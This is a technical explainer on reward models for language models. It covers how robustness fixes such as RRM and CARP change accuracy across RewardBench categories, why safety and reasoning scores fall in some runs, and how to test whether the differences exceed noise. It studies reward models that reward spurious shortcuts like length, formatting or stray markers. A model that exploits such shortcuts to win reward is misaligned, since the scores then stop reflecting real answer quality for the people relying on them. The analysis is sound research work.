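# Why a robustness fix helps some reward model categories and harms others

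## Reward models, robustness fixes and the categories used to score them

A reward model scores a language model's answers or picks the better of two. Developers train it on records of which answers people (or other models) preferred, then use it in place of those judges to select answers or train a language model further. Reward models learn shortcuts in training, and many give high scores to long or neatly formatted answers regardless of content. A robustness fix is a change meant to stop this. Researchers usually test a fix on a benchmark with several categories of question, and the results often vary by category. In *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), one such fix raised accuracy on deceptive chat questions by 14 points but lowered accuracy on reasoning questions by 4 points, compared with the same reward model without the fix.

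The right response to a result like that depends on what caused the loss. The loss is no reason to drop the fix if the benchmark was flawed, but it may well be if the fix destroyed information that the reward model needs.

### From preferences to a score

Preference data come as triples: a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. This number is a scalar reward. The link between such numbers and human choices comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, give the standard form:

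P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

This equals σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer, and a lead of 2 means about 88% for the leader. Training then minimises, on average over all the pairs,

loss = log(1 + exp(r(x, y_rejected) − r(x, y_chosen))).

The loss is about 0.13 when the model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, 0.69 when the two scores are tied, and 2.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points lower. Training therefore adjusts the model strongly on pairs it gets wrong and very little on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

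The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, and scores for different prompts are not comparable. More important here, the loss does not record why the chosen answer won, so a model can lower the loss by rewarding any property that distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same preference data equally well, and that a larger sample does not fix this.

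A pairwise reward model instead takes the prompt and both answers as one input, with the answers labelled A and B, and outputs a letter. The probability it gives to "A" is its estimate of the probability that A is better. Liu and colleagues used this design for *RRM* and randomly swapped the order of the answers so that the model could not learn to use position as a shortcut. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the pairwise model, which can also rank A over B, B over C and C over A, something no assignment of single scores allows. Other reward models write out a judgement before they name a winner. The models in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) draw up grading criteria for a chat question, or solve a reasoning problem themselves, before comparing the two answers.

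### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. A language model, called the policy in this setting, produces N answers to a prompt. The reward model scores them as r₁ to r_N, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest score, without changing the policy.

The other use is to train the policy. The usual objective is to maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

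where the second term measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point and β sets the price of drifting. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales. The size of the scores therefore matters as well as their order, and two reward models that rank every pair identically can still produce different policies. There is also a less direct route, which the *RRM* experiments took. The policy wrote five answers to each prompt, the reward model compared all ten pairs, and the best and worst answers became a new preference pair for training the policy.

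Benchmarks usually measure ranking accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Studies disagree on how well this predicts a reward model's usefulness. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between scores on its benchmark and best-of-N results across 113 reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, higher scores on the older RewardBench went with worse policies after training. Category accuracies are therefore sometimes only indirect evidence of how useful a reward model is.

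### Spurious features

A spurious feature is a property of answers that correlates with preference in the data without making an answer better. Length is the classic example. Liu and colleagues remark that if 80% of winning answers in a training set are the longer ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy there just by picking the longer answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists several other spurious features, with crude measures of them: the number of paragraph breaks, the share of an answer's words that also occur in the question, the number of exclamation marks, and the amount of bold type.

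Chen and colleagues found a stranger shortcut in Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a popular preference dataset. In about 30% of the data, every rejected answer contained a stray formatting marker that no chosen answer had, so a reward model could learn to judge those answers by spotting the marker. They discarded all of the affected data, even though this meant losing examples mainly from mathematics and code.

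Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if the expected true quality of an answer is the same whatever value the feature takes, with the prompt and all other measured features held fixed. Otherwise, the feature is relevant. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the list of measurable features and the particular collection of prompts and answers.

A feature can be spurious in one collection and relevant in another. Padding makes a chat reply longer but no better, while writing out the intermediate steps makes a maths solution longer and perhaps more likely to be right. A fix that treats length as spurious everywhere could then cause a real improvement in chat and a real decline in maths.

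### Four kinds of fix

One approach changes the training data by adding pairs in which the shortcut no longer predicts the winner, so that relying on it no longer helps the reward model. *RRM*, for example, adds pairs that include answers taken from other prompts. It labels an on-topic answer the winner over an off-topic one, and labels two off-topic answers a tie.

Another fix is to keep the data and add a consistency penalty, which raises the loss whenever the reward model gives different scores to two versions of an answer that differ only in wording or layout. In its simplest form, the penalty is λ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))², where y′ is the reworded answer and λ sets the strength. ODIN, a closely related method that Liu and colleagues compare with their own, splits the reward into a quality part and a length part. During training, it penalises correlation between the quality part and the actual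 length of the answer.

It is also possible to operate on a finished reward model from the inside. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, do this by removing a direction. As a language model processes an answer it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, from which the last layer derives the score. To find the direction for length, they average h over long-winded correct answers to maths questions, subtract the average over concise correct answers to the same questions, and scale the result to length one. Call it p. The fix replaces h with

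h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

and α = 1 removes the component along p entirely. Where the last layer is linear, with weights w, the effect on the score is easy to work out: it falls by α(p · h)(w · p). In other words the fix subtracts an amount proportional to how far the answer lies along p. If the model also encodes something useful along p, such as how thorough a derivation is, that goes too. SteerRM, one of the newer methods that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites, likewise edits the inside of the model, with the help of sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many separate features.

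The last option corrects the reward model's output without changing the model, for example with a length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted λ points for every hundred tokens, with λ set to 4 or 8. At the lower setting, an answer 200 tokens longer than its rival loses 8 more points. More refined versions estimate how strongly scores depend on length in a sample of answers, then subtract that effect. Both approaches apply a single correction to every category, so the fix is transparent and takes little compute, but it can't adjust for differences between categories.

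### What the categories contain

The four categories in the *RRM* result come from RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues assembled largely from existing test sets. Each item has a prompt, one chosen answer and one rejected answer, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Category | Items | Sources | How chosen and rejected answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval (290), MT-Bench (68) | Mostly a strong model against a much weaker one, or a high rating against a low one |
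| Chat Hard | 456 | LLMBar (419), MT-Bench (37) | Close in rating, or the rejected answer fits a subtly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | XSTest (404), refusals data from the Allen Institute for AI (200), Do-Not-Answer (136) | A refusal or harmless reply against a harmful one; in 250 items, a helpful answer against a refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | HumanEvalPack code in six programming languages (984), PRM800K maths (447) | A correct solution against a faulty one |

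The original paper is the better source for these sizes. Chen and colleagues list the same four numbers but swap two of them, giving 740 for reasoning and 1,431 for safety. A margin of error calculated from their list would make the safety score look more precise than it is. The original paper also has a mistake in an appendix, which gives the total as 2,958 when the subsets add up to 2,985.

Of the 456 items in Chat Hard, 319 come from the adversarial part of LLMBar, which was designed to fool automatic judges. A typical rejected answer is fluent and well laid out but answers a different question from the one asked. A reward model that relies on superficial features such as fluency and layout can do worse than chance here, so a fix aimed at those features would naturally be expected to show its largest gain in this category.

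In the Safety category, refusing is the preferred behaviour in 490 items and answering is preferred in 250. The 490 consist of 200 requests for dangerous or offensive content, 154 XSTest prompts that a model should refuse, and 136 Do-Not-Answer items, for which the chosen text is only "a harmless answer" and need not be a flat refusal. The 250 are XSTest prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, and they test for over-refusal, the habit of declining such requests. A reward model that always favoured the more cautious answer would score about 66% on the category while failing all 250.

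The Reasoning category combines code and maths items, which are built differently. Each code item pairs working code with a buggy version that often differs by only one or two tokens. Each maths item pairs a reference solution with a model's wrong one, so the two solutions may differ in format as well as in correctness. Lambert and colleagues weight maths and code equally within the category, so one maths item counts as much as about 2.2 code items. In each of the other three categories, all items count equally.

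*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is designed to expose reliance on style. It has 129 chat items, 529 maths items, 228 code items and 441 safety items, of which 284 call for a refusal and 157 call for an answer. (The running text gives 183 chat items, but the paper's table of statistics gives 129, and later users follow the table.) Each answer exists in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing each version of the chosen answer with each version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons per item. Hard accuracy covers the comparisons in which the rejected answer has the more elaborate style, easy accuracy covers those in which the chosen answer does, and normal accuracy covers those in which the styles are equal. A successful fix for style bias should raise hard accuracy, but it may well lower easy accuracy, where the bias had been helping.

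RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items in six categories: factuality (475), precise instruction following (160), maths (183), safety (450), focus (495) and ties (102). Focus, which tests whether an answer stays on the question, succeeds Chat Hard. Outside the ties category, each item has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Ties contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that a reward model favours good answers over bad ones by at least as much as it favours one good answer over another. Malik and colleagues built every safety item from one refusal and three compliant answers, with the refusal as the right choice, so a fix that makes a reward model more prone to over-refusal cannot lose points in that category.

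All three benchmarks were still in use in 2026. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results on all three, excluding ties, and Fein and colleagues tested their method on RewardBench 2.

### Candidate causes of an uneven result

When a fix raises one category's score and lowers another's, the simplest explanation is noise. The items are a finite sample, training involves chance, and averages can hide or exaggerate changes in the subsets. The benchmark may also contain an artifact, an accidental difference between chosen and rejected answers. If the unfixed model relied on that artifact, the lost points did not reflect an ability to judge the answers' quality. Finally, adding training pairs changes the mix of examples, and the model may learn one subject less well from the new mix than from the old one.

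Three more fundamental explanations remain. The fix may have removed information that was relevant to quality in the category that fell. Values may conflict, most plausibly in safety, where pushing a reward model towards refusals helps it on 490 RewardBench items and risks hurting it on 250. Or the scalar reward itself may be the problem, if one number cannot express standards that differ between kinds of question. Several explanations can apply to the same result, and the quick checks for noise and artifacts are worth running before anyone retrains a model.

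## Reading an uneven result: training on mismatched prompts

Liu and colleagues trained a robust reward model (RRM) by adding pairs with answers borrowed from other prompts. Its score rose on Chat Hard and fell on reasoning. Two other groups have since rerun the method with different data and models. Chat Hard scores improved every time, but safety and reasoning scores sometimes rose and sometimes fell, so the method alone does not explain a loss in either category.

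### Labelling borrowed answers

The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A prompt X and two answers Y₁ and Y₂ determine a contextual signal S, which is how much better one answer serves the prompt than the other. The two answers alone determine an artifact A, which covers length, bold type, stock phrases and anything else a reader could detect without seeing the prompt. The preference label C should depend only on S, but a reward model may also learn a link from A to C.

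Ordinary preference data cannot always rule that link out. Suppose the chance of preferring Y₁ is σ(β_s S + β_a A + α), and A is perfectly correlated with S. A model that puts all its weight on S then makes the same predictions as one that puts some of it on A. To separate the effects of S and A, the training data must include pairs in which the answers keep their style but are no longer relevant to the prompt.

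Liu and colleagues made such pairs by shuffling the dataset twice, which gave each prompt the chosen and rejected answers of two other prompts. Each prompt then had two on-topic answers and four off-topic ones. Six answers make 15 pairs, one of which is the original, and three rules supply the labels:

- Between the two on-topic answers, the original label stands.
- An on-topic answer beats an off-topic one (eight pairs). In four of the eight, the winner is the answer that people originally rejected.
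- Two off-topic answers tie (six pairs), so the target probability is 0.5.

The second rule assumes that a rejected answer is still an acceptable attempt, since a language model usually wrote it for that very prompt.

This should work because each answer is chosen in four of these mixed pairs under its own prompt and rejected in four under other prompts. Neither length nor any other property of the answer alone can therefore predict which answer is chosen. In the original data, about 60% of the chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones. After the additions, the lengths were much closer to balance.

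With fourteen new pairs for every old one, the original pairs would have been a small fraction of the data, and most of the new pairs were easy. So Liu and colleagues first trained the baseline, ran it on a random half of the new pairs, and kept only those where its probability was at least 0.2 away from the label. They kept a tie if the baseline gave either answer a probability of 0.7 or more, and a pair of on-topic and off-topic answers if it gave the on-topic one 0.8 or less. That left 2.4 million training examples, including the originals. By subtraction, about 1.7 million of them contained borrowed answers, roughly a third of the new pairs screened.

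The original data were a public mix of about 700,000 pairs from eight sources. UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions, supplied 340,025 pairs, and UltraInteract, which consists of reasoning problems, supplied 161,927. PKU-SafeRLHF, the one dedicated safety source, supplied only 26,874. The rest came from five sets of conversations and general instructions. (The listed counts add up to 796,391, because the builders of the mix later dropped pairs with similar scores.)

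In a separate test, Liu and colleagues planted a shortcut by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen answers. They trained a baseline and an RRM on the altered data, then used each to pick the best of 8 or 64 answers, some of which carried the phrase. The RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the baseline did, so the method works as intended, at least for this kind of shortcut.

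### The original scores and the authors' explanations

Liu and colleagues trained pairwise reward models from two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion and 2 billion parameters. Their RewardBench accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b-it, baseline | 97.77 | 51.54 | 78.54 | 94.58 | 80.61 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it, RRM | 96.51 | 65.57 | 83.90 | 90.62 | 84.15 |
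| Gemma-2-2b-it, baseline | 96.49 | 42.54 | 72.70 | 72.30 | 71.01 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it, RRM | 97.21 | 49.01 | 72.71 | 70.08 | 72.25 |

For the 9B model, they suggest that artifacts affect maths and coding less, and add that developers could instead reward responses in those subjects by checking them against known answers. The weaker effect of artifacts would explain why the fix did not improve the reasoning score, but not why the score fell by 4 points.

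Their guess about the 2B model is more relevant. They suggest that reasoning and safety may have a "context-free nature" that makes RRM do worse. But the drop in safety they try to explain does not appear in their table, where the score goes from 72.70 to 72.71.

Liu and colleagues are more candid about safety in an appendix on data filtering, where they acknowledge that the rules can make an unsafe answer the winner or declare a tie between a safe answer and an unsafe one. They suggest removing pairs whose winner gets a low score from a safety model, or having an AI judge check the new labels against written principles, but leave both for future work.

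### The same method on UltraFeedback alone

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained RRM to compare it with their own method, Crome. They used about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback alone and three base models, each in a pairwise and a Bradley-Terry version. The table gives the change from baseline to RRM, in percentage points, for these six comparisons and the two original ones.

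| Training data | Base model | Form | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000-pair mix | Gemma-2-9b-it | Pairwise | −1.3 | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| 700,000-pair mix | Gemma-2-2b-it | Pairwise | +0.7 | +6.5 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Pairwise | −0.8 | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Bradley-Terry | −0.1 | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 |
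| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | Pairwise | 0.0 | +12.0 | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | Bradley-Terry | +0.8 | +13.4 | +4.4 | +3.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma-2-2B | Pairwise | +1.3 | +10.4 | +5.6 | +32.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma-2-2B | Bradley-Terry | +0.7 | +11.1 | −0.1 | −5.9 |

The 9B reruns are averages of three training runs and the other reruns are single runs, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

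Chat Hard scores rise in all eight rows, by 6.5 to 14.0 points. This is unsurprising because the extra training pairs resemble the test. In most Chat Hard items, the rejected answer follows a different instruction from the one given, and RRM is trained on many pairs in which the rejected answer was written for a different prompt.

For the 9B pairwise model, however, the effects on safety and reasoning change sign with the training data. Safety changes by +5.4 with the large mix and −2.8 with UltraFeedback, while reasoning changes by −4.0 with the large mix and +1.4 with UltraFeedback.

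The most visible difference between the two studies is their training data, which could plausibly have affected the results. UltraInteract makes up a fifth of the large mix, which probably helps explain why the 9B baseline scored 94.6 on reasoning with that mix and only 85.9 with UltraFeedback. RRM's additions reduced the original pairs to about 29% of the final training set, so original UltraInteract pairs fell from about 20% of the examples to about 6%. UltraFeedback alone had less specialised reasoning data to dilute.

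Still, the two studies differ in other ways, and some of them could be just as important:

- **Amount of training.** Both used one pass through the data and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but Liu and colleagues had over ten times as many pairs and half the batch size (128 against 256). Their baseline received roughly 5,500 updates. The UltraFeedback baselines received about 230.
- **Form of the model.** With the same data and the same 9B base model, RRM lowered safety by 2.8 points in the pairwise version and raised it by 3.8 in the Bradley-Terry version. The data cannot account for that.
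- **Choice of pairs.** UltraFeedback has several answers to each prompt and so can yield many different sets of pairs. It supplied 340,025 pairs to one study and about 60,000 to the other.
- **Base model.** Srivastava and colleagues call their smallest model Gemma-2-2B in some places and Gemma-2-2B-IT, the instruction-tuned version, in others. Liu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned one.

Longer training may also explain much of the 32.6-point gain in reasoning, the most striking number in the table. The baseline in that row scored 46.7% on reasoning and 42.0% on safety, both below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had apparently learned very little in its 230 updates. Srivastava and colleagues report that their augmented dataset was about 3.5 times the size of the original, similar to RRM's, so the RRM version probably had around 800 updates.

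The same confound affects every comparison of RRM with its baseline, because RRM has more examples and trains on all of them. It is less worrying at the larger scale. Liu and colleagues found that one pass worked best there, which suggests that more passes over the original pairs would not have helped the baseline.

### The same data with opposite signs

A third set of runs counts heavily against the training mix as the whole explanation. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, drew 70,000 pairs at random from the same 700,000-pair mix that Liu and colleagues had used. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, once with RRM and once with their own method, CARP. If the mix determined which categories fall, RRM should again have lost on reasoning and held steady or gained on safety.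 It did the reverse. These are the changes from baseline in percentage points:

| Base model | Fix | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | RRM | −1.4 | +2.4 | −14.3 | +13.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | CARP | −0.8 | +4.2 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | RRM | +0.8 | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | CARP | −1.7 | +5.5 | −1.5 | +7.0 |

One candidate for the large safety losses is the way Lu and colleagues handled ties. A pairwise model can aim for a probability of 0.5, but the standard Bradley-Terry loss has no tie label, so they added a squared penalty on the difference Δ between the two scores. Srivastava and colleagues used a different tie loss for their own Bradley-Terry models,

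−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

whose slope is σ(Δ) − ½ and never exceeds one half. The slope of Δ² is 2Δ, which has no ceiling. At a difference of 4 points the slopes are 0.48 and 8, so if the two losses carry equal weight, the squared penalty pushes about 17 times as hard. A strong preference for a safe answer over an unsafe one is just what such a penalty would flatten. Nobody has tested whether this is what happened.

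Lu and colleagues also trained differently, going through the data twice at double the learning rate. Their reasoning scores correspond to whole numbers of items out of 1,431, so they apparently did not use RewardBench's equal weighting of maths and code. That makes their reasoning score mainly a code score.

The baseline's starting scores also matter. Across all ten comparisons of RRM with a baseline, the two largest falls in safety came from the two baselines with the highest safety scores (89.7 and 83.2), and the two largest gains in reasoning came from the two with the lowest reasoning scores (46.7 and 66.2). An uneven result can therefore reflect the baseline as much as the fix. A team whose safety score has dropped should check whether its baseline's score was unusually high before blaming the fix.

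### How the labelling rules could do harm

This explanation is inferred from the rules, since none of these studies tested it directly. RRM's causal graph doesn't allow for a property that makes an answer better regardless of the prompt. Anything a reader could detect without the prompt counts as an artifact, and the balanced wins and losses remove correct arithmetic as a predictor just as thoroughly as they remove length.

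Suppose one answer to "What is 12 × 8?" gives 96 and another gives 86. Under a prompt asking for a packing list, RRM labels them a tie because neither answers it. But 86 is the wrong product whatever the prompt. A reward model that has learned to spot bad arithmetic will favour 96, and training on the tie pushes that preference back towards 50:50.

Such pairs are not rare. Before filtering, two of the six ties for each prompt consist of the chosen and rejected answers to the same other prompt. When that prompt comes from UltraInteract, the pair may well be a correct solution and an incorrect one. The filter makes the problem worse because it keeps the ties where the baseline gave the two answers clearly different scores. Some of those differences come from length or layout, but others presumably come from real errors in the answers.

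In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found evidence that reward models can judge a solution without its question. A 7B model wrote up to 16 solutions to each maths problem, and a 1.5B reward model built to judge maths solutions picked the best. Average accuracy over four maths benchmarks was 64.4% without selection, 66.5% when the reward model chose among 16 solutions, and still 66.1% when the question was deleted from its input. The reward model must have been relying mostly on the solutions themselves. RRM's tie rule penalises this ability to judge a solution on its own whenever the prompt does not match.

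The rule that on-topic responses beat off-topic ones has a similar problem with refusals. Suppose one prompt asks how to break into a house and another asks for a poison recipe. "I can't help with that" is a good reply to both. But if the refusal was written for the poison prompt and is then paired with the burglary prompt, RRM labels it the loser, even against an on-topic answer that explains how to force the lock.

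This collision should be uncommon in the large mix, though. PKU-SafeRLHF supplies about 3% of the pairs, so an answer borrowed for one of its prompts has about a 3% chance of coming from another of them. This affects roughly 900 prompts per shuffle, in a training set of 2.4 million examples. The other sources also contain some harmful requests, but mislabelled refusals alone seem unlikely to move the safety score by many points. The generic wording of refusals may matter more, because they name few details of the prompt and a model that learns to reward such details is less likely to score them highly.

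Two objections weaken the whole account. First, the new labels do not contradict the old ones, because they apply to different prompts. A capable enough reward model could learn to treat all off-topic answers alike and still tell right from wrong among on-topic ones. Second, Xu and colleagues found that reward models do respond to mismatches. Pairing a solution with the wrong question disturbed the scores more than leaving the question out. The rules would then do harm only to the extent that training on mismatched prompts affects how the model scores answers to matched ones.

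The other objection is that Crome also labels off-topic answers as ties, yet it beat its baseline on both safety and reasoning in all six of Srivastava and colleagues' comparisons. Ties are therefore not enough to cause a loss. They could still lower scores, but Crome's other training pairs, which contrast better and worse versions of an on-topic answer, could more than make up for it.

### Favouring the prompt without borrowed answers

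CARP also rewards a connection to the prompt, but it never puts an answer under the wrong one. The idea behind it is that if an answer really addresses its prompt, it should be possible to work out the prompt from the answer. Lu and colleagues took 20,000 prompts with four answers each and passed the answers through a sparse autoencoder to obtain a list of active features, u. They then trained a linear decoder to predict the prompt's embedding x, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. The error in that prediction is the answer's alignment score,

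s = ‖Lu + b − x‖²,

where L and b are the decoder's fitted weights. A lower score means a closer fit to the prompt. Using four answers per prompt helps because their shared content reflects the prompt, while quirks of style tend to cancel out.

In a test on 300 pairs, the decoder ranked the original answer above a padded or flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, no better than chance. So s measures relevance but carries almost no information about which answer people preferred.

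Lu and colleagues add the score to the usual loss, which becomes

−log σ((r_chosen − r_rejected) + k(s_chosen − s_rejected)).

If ordinary training would have produced a reward f, this loss is minimized when r = f − k·s. So the reward model learns to subtract a penalty for a poor fit to the prompt, and k scales that penalty. The model doesn't need a decoder after training.

The fix had some of the intended effect on style. Lu and colleagues compared a lengthened answer with a shortened version of the same content. The 9B baseline chose the shorter version only 24.6% of the time, and CARP raised this to 48.0%, close to an even split. When both answers were long and one drifted off topic, the baseline chose the on-topic answer 50.0% of the time, and CARP raised this to 64.2%.

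For the question of safety, the most useful results are those for different values of k, because nothing else changes between the runs. In the 2B model, safety falls steadily as k rises, while Chat Hard and reasoning mostly improve:

| k | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 54.8 | 83.2 | 66.2 |
| 4,000 | 54.8 | 81.6 | 65.4 |
| 16,000 | 58.1 | 79.7 | 68.8 |
| 32,000 | 59.0 | 79.1 | 71.6 |
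| 64,000 | 62.7 | 77.4 | 72.5 |

The same trade-off is milder in the 9B model, where safety falls from 89.7 to 88.2 at the highest setting. This is better evidence than any comparison between the RRM studies that favouring relevance to the prompt can itself reduce safety.

Lu and colleagues expected this. A good refusal departs from what the prompt literally asks for, so it looks off-topic to the decoder, while a harmful answer looks relevant. They therefore switch off the extra term for any pair in which the chosen answer's score exceeds the rejected one's by more than a threshold τ, where a higher score means a less relevant answer. At τ = 0.005, this exempts about 7% of the training data. Raising τ to 1, which by their formula should exempt almost nothing, cut the 2B model's safety score to 65.7, nearly 18 points below the baseline. Reasoning also fell below the baseline, to 64.4, but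 safety fell by far the most. Setting τ to 0 exempts every pair in which the chosen answer looks less relevant than the rejected one, and safety was still 5 points below the baseline.

The evidence that RRM's rules harm reasoning is weaker. CARP's gains show that attention to the prompt does not by itself hurt reasoning, so the tie labels are the remaining possible cause. But RRM lost on reasoning in only three of the ten comparisons and gained in the other seven, which also used tie labels.

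### Experiments that would settle it

A partial test may need no new training, because Liu and colleagues have already trained a version of RRM without the ties. They found it about as good for training a policy. The resulting policy scored 8.44 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 8.31 with the ties, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 51.7%, against 52.5%. They did not report the reward model's accuracy by category. If the ties cause the loss on reasoning, the version without them should score close to the baseline's 94.6 in that category, not RRM's 90.6.

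Anyone with both a baseline reward model and RRM can also run a test that takes little compute. Both models score pairs of right and wrong solutions twice, once under the correct question and once under an unrelated one. Under the unrelated question, RRM should show a smaller gap between right and wrong solutions than the baseline, because it was trained to treat such pairs as ties. If the explanation is right, RRM's gap under the correct question should be smaller too. If it isn't, the tie labels have not affected scoring under the correct question, and the loss has another cause. The equivalent test for refusals is to swap them between harmful requests and check whether RRM, unlike the baseline, scores a harmful on-topic answer above the swapped refusal.

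The full experiment is to retrain RRM with selected pairs removed. One version would leave out ties between a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. Another would leave out pairs in which a borrowed refusal loses under a harmful prompt. A control would leave out the same number of new pairs at random. Every version, and the baseline, should use the same form of model and the same number of updates, and should be trained several times on both the large mix and UltraFeedback alone. If the explanation is right, dropping the maths ties should restore maths accuracy, dropping the refusal pairs should restore accuracy on harmful requests, and Chat Hard should keep its gain in both cases.

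## Checking whether the differences exceed noise and averaging effects

Liu and colleagues published RRM's category scores without error bars. For the 9B model, three of the four changes are too large to be explained by the particular items in RewardBench, but the drop in the chat score could be. For the 2B model, almost none of the changes clearly exceed this kind of noise. Scores also vary when a model is retrained, which benchmark tables often don't show.

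### How far a score can move by chance

If a reward model ranks a share p of n items correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). It measures how much the score would typically vary if the benchmark contained n different items of the same kind. For two models whose errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If the two models are equally good, a gap of two standard errors or more occurs about 5% of the time.

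On the 1,431 reasoning items, the 9B baseline has a standard error of 0.60 points and RRM has one of 0.77, which combine to 0.98. The loss of 4 points is therefore about four standard errors. The same calculation for every category gives:

| Category | Items | Change (points) | Change (items) | Standard error (points) | Change ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | −1.3 | −4.5 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
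| Chat Hard | 456 | +14.0 | +64 | 3.2 | +4.3 |
| Safety | 740 | +5.4 | +40 | 2.0 | +2.6 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | −4.0 | −57 | 1.0 | −4.1 |

(The half item in chat is probably a tie. RRM's 96.51% corresponds to 345.5 correct answers out of 358.)

The evidence from the 2B results is much weaker. The Chat Hard gain of 6.5 points is just under two standard errors, and the reasoning loss of 2.2 points is 1.3 standard errors. Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for that loss, but it may just be noise.

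For scores close to 100%, the usual interval of two standard errors either side is inaccurate and can run past 100%. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses the Wilson interval instead:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

The 95% Wilson interval for the baseline's 350 correct chat items out of 358 is 95.7% to 98.9%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports Wilson intervals of about ±3 percentage points for categories of 767 to 1,074 items. Such intervals suit a single score but are a poor way to compare two models on the same items, because they can overlap even when the difference is real.

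### Counting the items on which the models disagree

A baseline and its fixed version answer the same questions and usually make many of the same mistakes. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the rest: the b items that only the baseline ranks correctly and the c items that only the fixed model does. If the fix made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

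z = (b − c)/√(b + c),

and when b + c is small, the exact binomial probability is better. The legal study uses the exact version because some of its subsets are small, one with only 47 pairs.

Liu and colleagues did not publish item-level results, so b and c are unknown for RRM, but the published scores limit their possible values. In reasoning, the baseline made about 78 errors and RRM about 134. If the two models shared no errors, z would be 3.9. If RRM repeated every error the baseline made, b would be about 57, c would be 0, and z would be 7.5. The loss is clear at either extreme. Between the same extremes, z ranges from 2.4 to 6.3 for Safety and from 3.3 to 8.0 for Chat Hard.

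The evidence for a real loss in chat would be strongest if RRM repeated all eight of the baseline's errors and added four or five of its own. Even with five added errors, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.06, so the chat loss can't be significant at the 5% level, however the errors overlap.

The amount of disagreement also determines how small a change a benchmark can detect. The legal study estimates that it has about a 90% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement with 156 pairs, which implies that the models disagree on roughly 15% of pairs. If they disagreed on 40%, the chance would be about 50%.

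### Weights and repeated problems inside reasoning

The reasoning figures above weight all 1,431 items equally, but Lambert and colleagues give maths and code equal weight. A 4-point loss is therefore only approximately 57 items. It could be about 35 if the loss was all in maths, or 78 if it was all in code. This has little effect on the conclusion, because the loss would still be about three standard errors even if all the errors were in maths and the two models shared none of them.

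With item-level results, a paired bootstrap correctly accounts for the weights of a benchmark's subsets. *Spatial Query Execution as Verifiable Rewards for Multi-step Spatial Reasoning* (2026) describes the procedure for benchmarks made of several subsets. Each repetition resamples items with replacement within each subset, uses the same sample for both models, and recomputes their overall scores with the benchmark's own weights. The spread of the score differences across 10,000 repetitions gives the confidence interval.

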